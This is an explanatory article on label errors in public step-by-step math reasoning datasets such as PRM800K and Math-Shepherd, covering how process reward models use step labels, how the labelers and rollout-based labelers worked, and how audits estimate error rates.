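# Label errors in public datasets of step-by-step math reasoning

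## Step labels and what counts as a labeling error

Language models usually solve a math problem by writing out a chain of steps that ends in an answer. A *step label* marks whether one step of such a solution is correct. Researchers collect hundreds of thousands of step labels to train *process reward models* (PRMs), which score each step of a solution, and they collect smaller, more carefully labeled sets to test how well those models find errors. The two best-known public training sets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, both date from 2023. People labeled PRM800K for OpenAI, while a program computed the labels in Math-Shepherd. How many labels in either set are wrong depends on what counts as an error.

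A small case comes from *ProcessBench* (2025), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, a test set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The model Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered in five steps, which run in short:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any whole number k.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
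3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. So n = 28.

Step 3 is wrong. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), not the solution's cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The solution's identity has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, cos 60° is 1/2, while cos 120° is −1/2. The correct identity turns 208° into 152°, so the right answer is 152. The error is easy to miss, partly because the similar identity sin θ = sin(180° − θ) is true.

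### How a reward model uses the labels

A PRM reads the problem and the solution and produces, after each step i, a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Training compares rᵢ with the label yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, use the standard cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps:

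loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

With the correct label on step 3 (y = 0), the penalty is 2.3 for a model that gives the step a score of 0.9 and about 0.1 for a model that gives it 0.1. If the label is flipped to y = 1, the two penalties are swapped, and training pushes the model toward accepting the false identity.

An *outcome reward model* scores a whole solution by whether its final answer is right. It trains on the same kind of loss but with one label per solution, which a program can produce by comparing the answer with a reference. The cosine solution gets a 0, which doesn't show that the error is in step 3. A solution that reached 152 through bad algebra would get a 1. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 51.8% of solutions with correct final answers to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, compared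 with 3.5% for grade-school problems.

Either model can be used for *best-of-N* selection, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. A PRM's step scores must first be combined into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), who introduced PRM800K in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the scores, which slightly penalizes long solutions. Wang and colleagues use the lowest score. The choice matters little. When Lightman and colleagues selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

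The other main use is reinforcement learning, where the scores act as rewards while a model learns to solve problems. An outcome reward model gives a single reward at the end of the response, whereas Wang and colleagues give one after every step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had their model propose 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one their PRM scored highest, and continued from there. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions.

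### The first error, and the trouble with what follows it

Step 4 of the cosine solution shows why many datasets stop labeling at the first mistake. Its equation, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true, but the step only carries a false result forward. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of such steps as ambiguous, so they ask only for a *first-error label*, which gives the position of the earliest wrong step or marks that no step is wrong. The cosine item has the label 2 in their data, meaning step 3, because they count from 0.

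Lightman and colleagues also supervised their PRM only up to the first wrong step. They did this to make the comparison with outcome labels fair and to keep labeling costs down, since a person without an answer key already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

Teams that do label later steps follow different rules:

- Uesato and colleagues define each label as whether the steps *so far* are correct, so everything from the first major mistake onward is wrong. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all get a 0.
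- Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, likewise fail any step derived from an earlier mistake, as a strict competition marker would.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a softer rule: a later step is wrong if it takes the earlier error as a load-bearing premise. Step 5 clearly does. Step 4 has a fair claim to a "correct", since its equation holds whatever step 3 says.

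Two careful people could therefore label the same five steps differently and both be following their instructions.

### Mistakes, disagreements, and labels of something else

The simplest kind of label error is a plain mistake, such as when a labeler confuses the cosine identity with the sine one and marks step 3 correct. The same labeler would change the mark after seeing the check at 60°, and the mark is wrong under any labeling rule.

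A label can also look wrong because the auditor and the labeler used different rules. Suppose the cosine solution had included the true but useless remark that cos 568° = cos 928°. Under the PRM800K instructions, a step is positive if it is correct, reasonable and makes progress, neutral if it is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and negative otherwise, so this remark would be negative if the labeler judged it unreasonable in context. An auditor who checks only whether each step is true will therefore count some PRM800K negatives as errors even though the labelers followed their instructions. The error types that Zheng and colleagues list for their annotators (mathematical, logical, conceptual, and missing conditions or justifications that affect validity) do not include wasted effort. Uesato and colleagues use a third rule, in which a "major mistake" is either a false statement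 or any step after which the solver cannot reach the right answer without undoing it.

Missing justification causes a similar problem, and there is some evidence of how it affects benchmark scores. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labeled proofs with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Their labels mark the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A model trained on their labels beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. They attribute most of that gap to the difference in rules. They have not tested this directly, but it is consistent with a longer training run, in which the number of solutions where the model flagged a step before the one labeled in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379.

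Some labels measure something other than correctness. A *rollout* is one continuation of a partial solution to a final answer, sampled from a model called the *completer*. A *Monte Carlo label* is a step label computed from how many rollouts from that step reach the known answer. The *hard* version is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise; the *soft* version is the share that succeed. Math-Shepherd's labels are of this type, and Wang and colleagues explicitly define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that predicting future success is the job of a value model, while a PRM should judge the current step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes the labels as highly sensitive to the completer.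 A Monte Carlo label can therefore be accurate about the completer's chances of success but wrong about whether the step is correct.

Formal checking can also mislabel steps, because Lean can reject a sound step over how it was encoded. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a language model to review rejected steps that seemed to fail because of the formalization, 30 from each of four classes. The model classified 23 to 28 of the 30 steps in each class as mathematically sound.

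### Which way a label is wrong

A *false positive label* marks a wrong step correct, and a *false negative label* marks a correct step wrong. (Lightman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.) A label that gives the position of the first mistake is *early* if it points to a step before the true first mistake and *late* if it points to a step after it. An early label implies a false negative label on the step it points to, and a late one implies a false positive label on the step with the true first mistake.

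The table shows records that different labelers might produce for the cosine solution. The careful human's record matches the published ProcessBench label. The hurried-human and rollout records are invented, but each shows an ordinary labeling mistake.

| Labeler | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human | correct | correct | wrong | – | – | step 3 |
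| Hurried human who knows the answer is 152 | correct | correct | correct | correct | wrong | step 5 (late) |
| Hurried human without the answer | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | none (missed) |
| Hard labels, strong completer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | step 4 (late) |
| Hard labels, weak completer | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | step 2 (early) |

With the strong completer, one lucky rollout is enough to label step 3 correct. Suppose that of eight continuations from step 3, seven follow the false identity to 28 and one goes back, notices the sign and reaches 152. The hard label is then 1 and the soft label 0.125. The weak completer makes the opposite error. It solves the problem so rarely that all eight rollouts from step 2 miss, even though nothing is wrong at that point. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain early and late error positions in the same way, and attribute the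 early ones mostly to questions the completer can seldom answer.

Another option is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to label each step as correct or incorrect. Zheng and colleagues gave this item to QwQ-32B-Preview, which tested the identity at 30°, found that cos 150° is negative, and correctly identified step 3 as the first error.

### Error rates per step and per solution

A small error rate per step can become a large one per solution. If each label has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that a ten-step solution carries at least one wrong label is

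1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. Real solutions are often longer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives a median of 12 steps for the PRM800K solutions used in its experiments, which raises the figure to about 22%. The same data have a median first error at step 5, however, and a labeler who stops there has placed only five labels, with about a 10% chance of a slip somewhere among them.

This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that labeling errors are independent. A labeler who has misunderstood the problem will probably mislabel several steps in a row, and when errors cluster this way, the same per-step error rate affects fewer solutions. Still, reports of "2% wrong" and "18% wrong" may describe the same dataset, so comparing them requires checking whether each rate is per step or per solution.

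Benchmarks face a related choice of what to average. In Hard2Verify 58% of the steps are correct, so a model that approved everything would match 58% of the labels without finding a single error. ProcessBench avoids this by scoring solutions with and without errors separately. Let A₁ be the share of erroneous solutions where the model names exactly the recorded first wrong step, and A₂ the share of error-free solutions that it passes. *ProcessBench F1* is their harmonic mean:

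F1 = 2 · A₁ · A₂ / (A₁ + A₂)

A model that approves everything has A₁ = 0, so its F1 is zero. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K had A₁ = 48.0% and A₂ = 90.1% on problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, which gives an F1 of 62.6. For a PRM, the predicted error is typically the first step whose score falls below a cutoff, which is 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). A near miss counts as wrong, so answering "step 4" on the cosine item scores the same as approving the whole solution. F1 measures agreement with the recorded labels, so a model also gets no credit for finding a real error that the annotators overlooked.

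### What an audit needs

To estimate the rate of label errors, an auditor needs a random sample of the labels, a judge better qualified than the original labeler, a written rule for what counts as wrong, and a confidence interval around the result.

Audits most often go wrong in the choice of sample, because auditors are tempted to check only suspicious items. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) deliberately checked only such items in ten image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged likely errors, five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item that was checked, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. That percentage covers only flagged labels. Dividing the confirmed errors by the size of the whole dataset gives an average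 error rate of 3.3%, which Northcutt and colleagues call a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged items. They also separated clear errors, where a majority agreed on a different label, from items where reviewers saw both labels, neither, or could not agree. Sometimes all five reviewers agreed on a different label even though the original was right.

Labeling the steps of an olympiad proof takes more expertise than labeling photos of animals, because the labeler must be able to follow the whole argument. Even labelers who can do this disagree. Uesato and colleagues had two raters look for wrong steps in solutions with correct answers. One of their best systems had an error rate of 0.5% if both raters had to object and 6.5% if one objection was enough.

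The precision of an estimated error rate also depends on sample size. Finding 5 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%, while finding 50 in 1,000 gives about 4% to 6.5%. These intervals assume the labels are independent, so an auditor who samples whole solutions and checks every step should expect a wider interval than the step count suggests.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited their own Lean-based labels before filtering them. They had Claude Opus 5 judge 100 proofs without seeing the labels, and 99 of its answers were usable. It disputed the label on 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. If those 47 were a random sample, the judge would dispute the label on somewhere between 30% and 57% of all proofs labeled incorrect. The judge also makes mistakes, and its F1 was 84.5 when prompted on ProcessBench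 in the same paper. In response to the audit, the researchers dropped every proof whose first failure was in the formalization. In the two largest error classes they kept, the judge still rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound.

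## PRM800K: how people labeled the steps and what checks of them show

PRM800K has no known expert audit, so the share of its step labels that are wrong is unknown. OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of how it screened and monitored the labelers. The only known re-check since then used a language model, covered only negative labels and has no reported error rate. Label quality is better measured in a much smaller dataset that DeepMind researchers described in 2022, which gives some idea of what to expect in PRM800K.

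### The 2022 precursor

Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 model-written solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if any. To make the most of a small budget, the researchers used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

Candidates to label PRM800K had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions. The researchers chose solutions for which three of them agreed on where the mistake was. Only 21 of 91 candidates joined the annotator pool.

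The researchers later dropped everything labeled by four of the 21 annotators, which was 21% of the original training data. They had given 20% of the problems to more than one annotator, and these four agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. When the researchers read through the disagreements, they found that the four had typically made the errors. The researchers also dropped problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous.

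The remaining annotators agreed on the position of the first mistake 92% of the time. If every disagreement means that one of two people is wrong, each person misplaces the first mistake in about 4% of solutions. The true figure could be higher, because two people can make the same labeling error. The researchers also measured agreement on the same problems they had used to remove the weak annotators, though they expect the resulting bias to be small.

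Agreement was worse on a separate set of solutions, all with correct final answers, that the team used to evaluate its models. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but most of these solutions were sound, so raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34, compared with 0.915 on the training problems. A kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 80%. Uesato and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

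### How the PRM800K labelers worked

PRM800K has about 80 times as many labels, on harder problems from MATH. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) recalled that the team ended up hiring math and physics PhD students who wanted a job similar to a teaching assistantship with slightly better pay. The students rated steps that a version of GPT-4 had written.

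Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct final answer because it sometimes helps them notice their own misunderstandings. The team withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labelers toward one way of solving each problem.

The work had two phases, which differed a good deal:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 40,000 labels | the other 95% or so |
| Material | several candidate steps at each point | complete solutions, written in advance |
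| Labeler's own steps | allowed if every candidate was negative | not allowed |
| Usual stopping point | end of the solution | first negative step |
| Screening test | none described | 30 questions |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% |

OpenAI changed the procedure because phase 1 was slow. Candidate steps were often repetitive, and solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress.

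In one of the released phase 2 records, for example, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. GPT-4 wrote 16 steps and answered 320,000. The labeler rated the first two steps neutral and the third negative, because it factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeler also rated four alternative versions of step 3, three of them neutral and one negative. The remaining 13 steps of GPT-4's solution have no labels. The labeler spent a little over four and a half minutes on the whole task.

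Across both phases, 73.1% of steps are labeled correct. If that figure counts neutral steps as correct, about 215,000 of the 800,000 labels are negative, or nearly three per solution. A solution has at most one first mistake, so most negative labels must be on these alternative steps, and an audit that checked only the first mistake in each solution would miss them.

The raw PRM800K collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. OpenAI released all of it but trained on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions. It left out the control questions and labels from tasks that the labeler could not complete, for example because the problem was broken or was taking too long. Lightman and colleagues also removed labelers whose quality slipped, but they do not list those people's earlier labels among the data they discarded. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, discarded the past work of unreliable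 annotators.

### What the 75% threshold implies

Before phase 2, every labeler answered 30 control questions. Researchers had already marked which steps in these solutions could reasonably be labeled incorrect, and OpenAI admitted only people who agreed with those marks at least 75% of the time. Phase 2 then ran in ten rounds, which the team called generations. In each round, the researchers mixed another 10 to 20 control questions into the ordinary work. They used the results to decide which labelers to remove and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

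The threshold was the lowest score that got someone into the project, so it does not mean that 25% of the labels are wrong. Lightman and colleagues report neither the average score nor how many people failed.

The published description leaves open whether the 75% threshold counts individual steps or whole solutions. If it counts steps, 25% of the labels from someone at the threshold would be wrong. If it counts solutions, that person would misjudge one solution in four. PRM800K has an average of 10.7 labels per solution, and marking the first mistake at the wrong step usually produces one clearly wrong label, so about 2.3% of the person's labels would be wrong.

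A 30-question test is also fairly noisy. Someone whose true agreement rate is 65% would still get at least 23 of 30 right about 12% of the time. The later control questions should have caught some of these people, but only after they had labeled real data.

Control questions may also be easier or harder than the rest of the work. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on solutions where three researchers agreed, which favors clear mistakes. Lightman and colleagues do not describe how they chose their control questions. Their scoring may also have been lenient, because a researcher could mark more than one step as reasonable to reject, while a first-error label marks only one step.

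The screening makes it unlikely that careless people labeled much of PRM800K, but the error rate could still be below 2% of labels or above 10%.

### Why OpenAI showed labelers convincing wrong solutions

In phase 2 the researchers generated many solutions to each problem, kept those with wrong final answers, and sent labelers the ones that their current best PRM scored highest. If a solution has a wrong answer and a high score, the PRM must have rated at least one bad step as good. The researchers chose these solutions to spend money only on labels that could improve the PRM, and they retrained it on the new labels after each round.

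The same procedure removes the easy cases. Since the step scores multiply, a solution can score 0.5 only if every step, including the wrong one, scores at least 0.5. If the PRM detects an arithmetic slip, that step's low score reduces the product and keeps the solution out of the queue. The remaining errors are ones that a model trained on earlier human labels scored as plausible, and many of them will look plausible to people too. Because solutions were selected by rank, however, some unconvincing ones were still included, such as the greatest-common-factor solution, which the PRM scored at only 0.011.

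Labelers knew the correct answer, so they could usually tell when a solution contained a mistake and keep looking for it. But a tired labeler could instead just mark the last step negative. That label is always defensible because the last step states a wrong answer, even if the real mistake came much earlier. This would produce a late label like the one the hurried human gave the cosine solution.

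Anyone could look for this in the released files by counting how often the first negative label falls on the final step. The count would need care because the phase 2 instructions sometimes require a negative label there. In one of their examples, the solution factors x² + x = 0, divides by x on the assumption that x is not 0, and answers x = −1. The division is valid under that assumption, so the negative label goes on the answer, which omits x = 0.

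Retraining after each round might also have compounded labeling mistakes. If labelers regularly missed a certain kind of error, the next PRM would learn to accept it and would select more solutions containing it for them to label. They might then catch the error or miss it again, but there is no published evidence for either outcome.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. They got this figure from a smaller experiment in which their large PRM, rather than people, supplied all the labels. If people make more mistakes on convincing wrong solutions, the benefit would be smaller for human labeling.

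### Kinds of labeling error

The published material has no confirmed case of a PRM800K labeler overlooking a mistake. The closest examples are wrong steps that the finished PRM accepted. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each color. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4 counted 30 possible outcomes and 5 favorable ones, one for each color, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the color she moved and can return either one, so there are 10 favorable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

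A person could easily miss this for the same reason the PRM did. Other accepted errors look easier to spot. One solution lists 14 terms of a sequence that visibly starts again at the eleventh term, then gives its period as 12 terms.

Lightman and colleagues also noticed that their PRM was slightly biased toward positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they compensated by treating a step as wrong if the PRM gave "negative" a probability above 20%. Missed errors in the training labels could cause this bias, but so could the unusual mix of solutions in PRM800K, which makes the bias weak evidence about the labels.

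Uesato and colleagues give an example from their own data of a valid step marked negative. The problem was to find how many fish two people caught. The model correctly added 19 and 13 to get 32, left a blank line, and gave the final answer. An annotator marked the blank line as a mistake, but the researchers considered the solution correct.

They picked this example and four others at random from one model's solutions that annotators had rejected despite correct answers. Another of the five rejections is at least debatable. The rejected step correctly gives the cost of 60 cookies at $0.10 each as $6, but its calculator expression contains 0.1000000000000002 in place of 0.1. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

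PRM800K labelers could also follow their instructions and reject a true step because it was hard to check. The phase 2 instructions allow about 30 seconds to verify a step, or a little more if the labeler is rusty in that area of math. Labelers were to mark a step negative if it seemed to need pencil and paper, because the model should have explained it better.

Some steps rated neutral arguably deserved a positive rating. *Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) shows part of a phase 1 record from July 2022. The problem asks how many two-digit integers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. One step suggests thinking first about remainders on division by 8, and the labeler rated it neutral. The later phase 2 instructions reserve neutral for steps that neither add insight nor set a direction, so this step arguably deserved a positive rating under them.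 Similarly, in phase 2, the labeler of the greatest-common-factor solution gave a neutral rating to the suggestion to factor both numbers into primes, even though the reference solution uses that method.

These ratings can hardly be called errors. Under the phase 2 instructions, stating the definition of n! could be either positive or neutral, and labelers should use their judgment without worrying about perfect consistency. Lightman and colleagues also describe the neutral label in two ways. In their main text, it is for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, but in their summary of the instructions, a neutral step must be correct, reasonable and easy to check.

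"Let's Verify Step by Step" reports that counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive lowered its model's best-of-N accuracy by only 0.8 points when the step scores were multiplied. The distinction between neutral and positive steps matters more to anyone who trains a model to tell useful steps from merely true ones.

**Faulty answer grading.** A program decided which solutions had wrong final answers, and it sometimes rejected correct ones. Formatting differences can cause this. The reference answer to the greatest-common-factor problem, for example, has a LaTeX spacing command in the middle of the number, so a character-by-character comparison would reject "40,000". OpenAI's grader strips out such formatting and uses algebra software to compare expressions, but according to its documentation, it still rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones.

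Choosing the highest-scoring "wrong" solutions makes these grading errors more common in the labelers' queue than in the full pool, because a good PRM tends to give a high score to a correct solution that the program rejected. Some of the 13.2% of phase 2 solutions that end correctly entered the queue this way. The researchers added others on purpose but do not give a breakdown.

A grading error does not always produce a bad step label, because the labeler can see that the two answers are equivalent and rate every step positive. But a labeler who expects to find a mistake may mark a correct step as wrong. A wrong answer key would be more serious, because the labeler would be looking for an error on the basis of false information. In his talk, Lightman made an offhand estimate that roughly 6% of GSM8K problems have mistakes in their answers. GSM8K is a different dataset, and he gave no figure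 for MATH.

### Re-checks since the release

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, carried out the only known re-check of PRM800K labels on any scale. They wanted to train a PRM that identifies the type of error in a step before scoring it, so they needed to know what was wrong with each step labeled negative. They used an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to judge each of these steps on its mathematics, its consistency with the problem and earlier steps, and whether it was an efficient way forward. They dropped the steps that the model passed on all three criteria.

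Including efficiency makes this test fairer than one that checks only truth, because PRM800K labelers could reject a true step for leading nowhere. The prompt also listed unclear statements under efficiency. This overlaps only partly with the PRM800K rule against badly explained steps, because a clearly worded step can still take too long to verify.

Pala and colleagues do not report how many labels they dropped or describe any human review of them. They kept about 345,000 samples from PRM800K, but without a matching count from before the filter, the share dropped can't be calculated. Even that share would not be an error rate, because flagged labels are often right, as about half were in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*. Pala and colleagues also accepted every positive and neutral label as it stood, so any mistakes that the original labelers missed are still in their data.

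A model trained only on the filtered version of PRM800K had an average ProcessBench F1 of 65.2, compared with 58.5 for an earlier model that the Qwen team had trained on PRM800K. The error types explain little of the gap, because a version of the model trained on step correctness alone still reached 64.9. Better labels might explain some of it, but Pala and colleagues also changed the training format and treated neutral steps as not fully correct, and they did not test the filter separately.

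Other researchers have mostly treated PRM800K's labels as correct. Pala and colleagues note that teams who train PRMs to write out their reasoning typically keep only the model judgments that match human step labels, which discards the disagreements an auditor would want to read. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also used the original labels as the baseline when testing the effect of artificial noise.

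Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, an index of activity in the dataset's repository, lists 19 entries. One user asked whether some of the training data was incorrect, and another questioned the correctness of the step ratings. Both issues are closed. Others asked about missing ratings and about the answer grader. People open issues when they notice something odd, so we could learn little from even a valid complaint about how common the problem is.

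The released control questions make it easy to check how often labelers agreed. Each record includes an anonymous labeler ID and indicates whether the task was a control question or part of the initial screening. All labelers received the same 30 screening questions, and the ten rounds of phase 2 added between 100 and 200 more control problems. Grouping these records by solution and calculating how often two labelers chose the same first mistake would allow a rough comparison with the 92% that Uesato and colleagues measured. No such calculation is known to have been published.

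The result would measure consistency rather than accuracy, since two labelers who both overlook Bob's second ball would agree on a wrong label. The documented record format also has no field for the researchers' own marks, so an expert would have to label the control solutions again to repeat the 75% test.

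## Math-Shepherd: labels computed from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd contains about 440,000 solutions. A program labeled each step by testing whether a language model could still reach the right answer from it. The Math-Shepherd paper reports a best accuracy of 86% for such labels, measured on 160 steps of grade-school math with a much larger model than the one that labeled the dataset. The accuracy of the dataset's own labels is unknown, but simple probability implies that the method tends to reject correct steps on hard problems and accept wrong steps on easy ones.

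### How the program labels a step

The program starts with a problem, its reference answer A, and a solution split into steps. To label step i, it gives the completer the problem and the first i steps, samples N rollouts, and compares each rollout's final answer aⱼ with A. The label is one of these:

- hard: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = A for at least one rollout j, otherwise 0
- soft: yᵢ = (number of rollouts with aⱼ = A) / N

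It then does the same for step i + 1, with new rollouts.

Math-Shepherd illustrates this labeling method with a degree-4 polynomial p(x) that has leading coefficient 1 and three known roots, 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find p(0) + p(4), and the reference answer is 24. The example solution ends in 20, so an outcome label would give the whole solution a 0. But its first step, p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r), is correct. Three continuations sampled from that step end in 24, 24 and 20, so its soft label is 2/3 and its hard label is 1.

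Because each step gets its own rollouts, the labels in one solution can contradict each other. Suppose step 3 gets a hard label of 0 and step 4 gets a 1. The completer could have written step 4 itself, so a success from step 4 shows that it could also have reached the correct answer from step 3. Step 3 got a 0 only because none of the rollouts sampled from it happened to do so.

To collect solutions, the team trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model, and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. As the completer, the team used LLemma-7B, an open math model they had trained further on MetaMATH, an augmented set of math problems. It produced eight rollouts per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward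 Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Math-Shepherd solutions cluster around five steps, which implies roughly 18 million rollouts.

The team trained its PRM on the hard labels, mostly for convenience, because the model could then learn to predict one of two special tokens, which stood for "has potential" and "no potential". Those names describe the labels better than "correct" and "wrong".

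Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024). They used soft labels, and their completer was the same model that had written the solutions.

### The check on 160 steps

Math-Shepherd compared labels from several completers with its own hand labels for 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. Hard labels from LLaMA2-70B matched the hand labels 86% of the time with four rollouts per step. LLaMA2-13B reached 85.0%. Older automatic methods, which compare each step with the steps of reference solutions, scored between 61.3% and 75.6%. The accuracy of the hard labels fell with more than four rollouts, and the paper suggests false positive labels as a possible cause.

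A sample of 160 steps gives a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, or a bit more if several steps came from the same solution. The gap between the two completers is about two steps.

A bigger problem is that the sample has no steps from MATH, which supplies about 60% of the solutions in the dataset. MATH was much harder than GSM8K for models of that generation. For example, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 trained on MetaMATH solved 66.6% of the GSM8K test problems but 19.2% of the MATH ones. The released labels also came from LLemma-7B with eight rollouts rather than LLaMA2-70B with four. Math-Shepherd reports that larger completers produce better labels, so the 86% figure is probably too high even for the GSM8K part.

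The 86% accuracy is also hard to judge because Math-Shepherd does not report how many of the 160 steps were correct. If 80% were, a program that labeled every step as correct would have scored 80%.

The figure may not hold for new problems. When the team removed the questions behind the 160 steps from the completer's training data, the completer's labels matched the human ones much less well. The team concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance, which is feasible for a dataset built from well-known training problems but not for problems the completer has never seen.

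### Two ways a hard label goes wrong

Suppose a step is correct and the completer goes on to reach the right answer with probability p. The hard label is wrong only if all N rollouts miss:

P(false negative label) = (1 − p)ᴺ

Now suppose the step is wrong, but the completer recovers and reaches the right answer anyway with probability q. A single recovery is enough to make the label wrong:

P(false positive label) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

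The table shows both rates for a correct step with p = 0.2 and a wrong step with q = 0.05. These values are only illustrative.

| Rollouts (N) | Correct step labeled wrong | Wrong step labeled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
| 8 | 17% | 34% |
| 16 | 3% | 56% |
| 64 | below 0.1% | 96% |

More rollouts reduce false negatives but increase false positives, which would explain why accuracy fell beyond four rollouts on GSM8K. If a completer succeeds from correct steps 80% of the time, all four rollouts fail for only about one correct step in 600, so extra rollouts mainly add false positives. On MATH, where the success rate may often be closer to 20%, four rollouts would be too few, so no single number of rollouts suits both halves of the dataset.

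A hard label is a noisy test of whether a step's success rate is above a cutoff, which is set by the number of rollouts and is unrelated to whether the step is true. With eight rollouts, a step is as likely to get a 1 as a 0 when its success rate is about 8%. With four rollouts that point is at 16%, and with 64 it is at 1%.

False negatives should be most common early in a solution, when the completer has the most steps left to generate. If it gets each remaining step right 85% of the time, it succeeds from a correct first step of a ten-step solution with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23, and eight rollouts all fail 12% of the time. From a correct eighth step, the success rate is 0.72, and eight rollouts almost never all fail. Zihan Wang and colleagues also noticed that their labels were noisier for early steps. When Zhang and colleagues built a similar dataset, they discarded every step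 after the first one labeled 0, so a single false negative near the start removed most of a solution.

Requiring two successes in eight instead of one would lower the false positive rate in the example from 34% to 6%, but raise the false negative rate from 17% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on their own data and got the best PRMs by accepting any step with at least one success.

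Soft labels avoid part of the problem, since extra rollouts only make them more precise estimates of p or q. In the 160-step check, they moved closer to the human labels as N grew. But a soft label of 0.2 may belong to a correct step in a hard problem or a wrong step in an easy one, and the PRM's training target is 0.2 in both cases.

It isn't clear whether soft or hard labels train better models. The Math-Shepherd team saw no substantial difference. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on raw data, but found that hard labels did clearly better after keeping only solutions where an LLM judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was.

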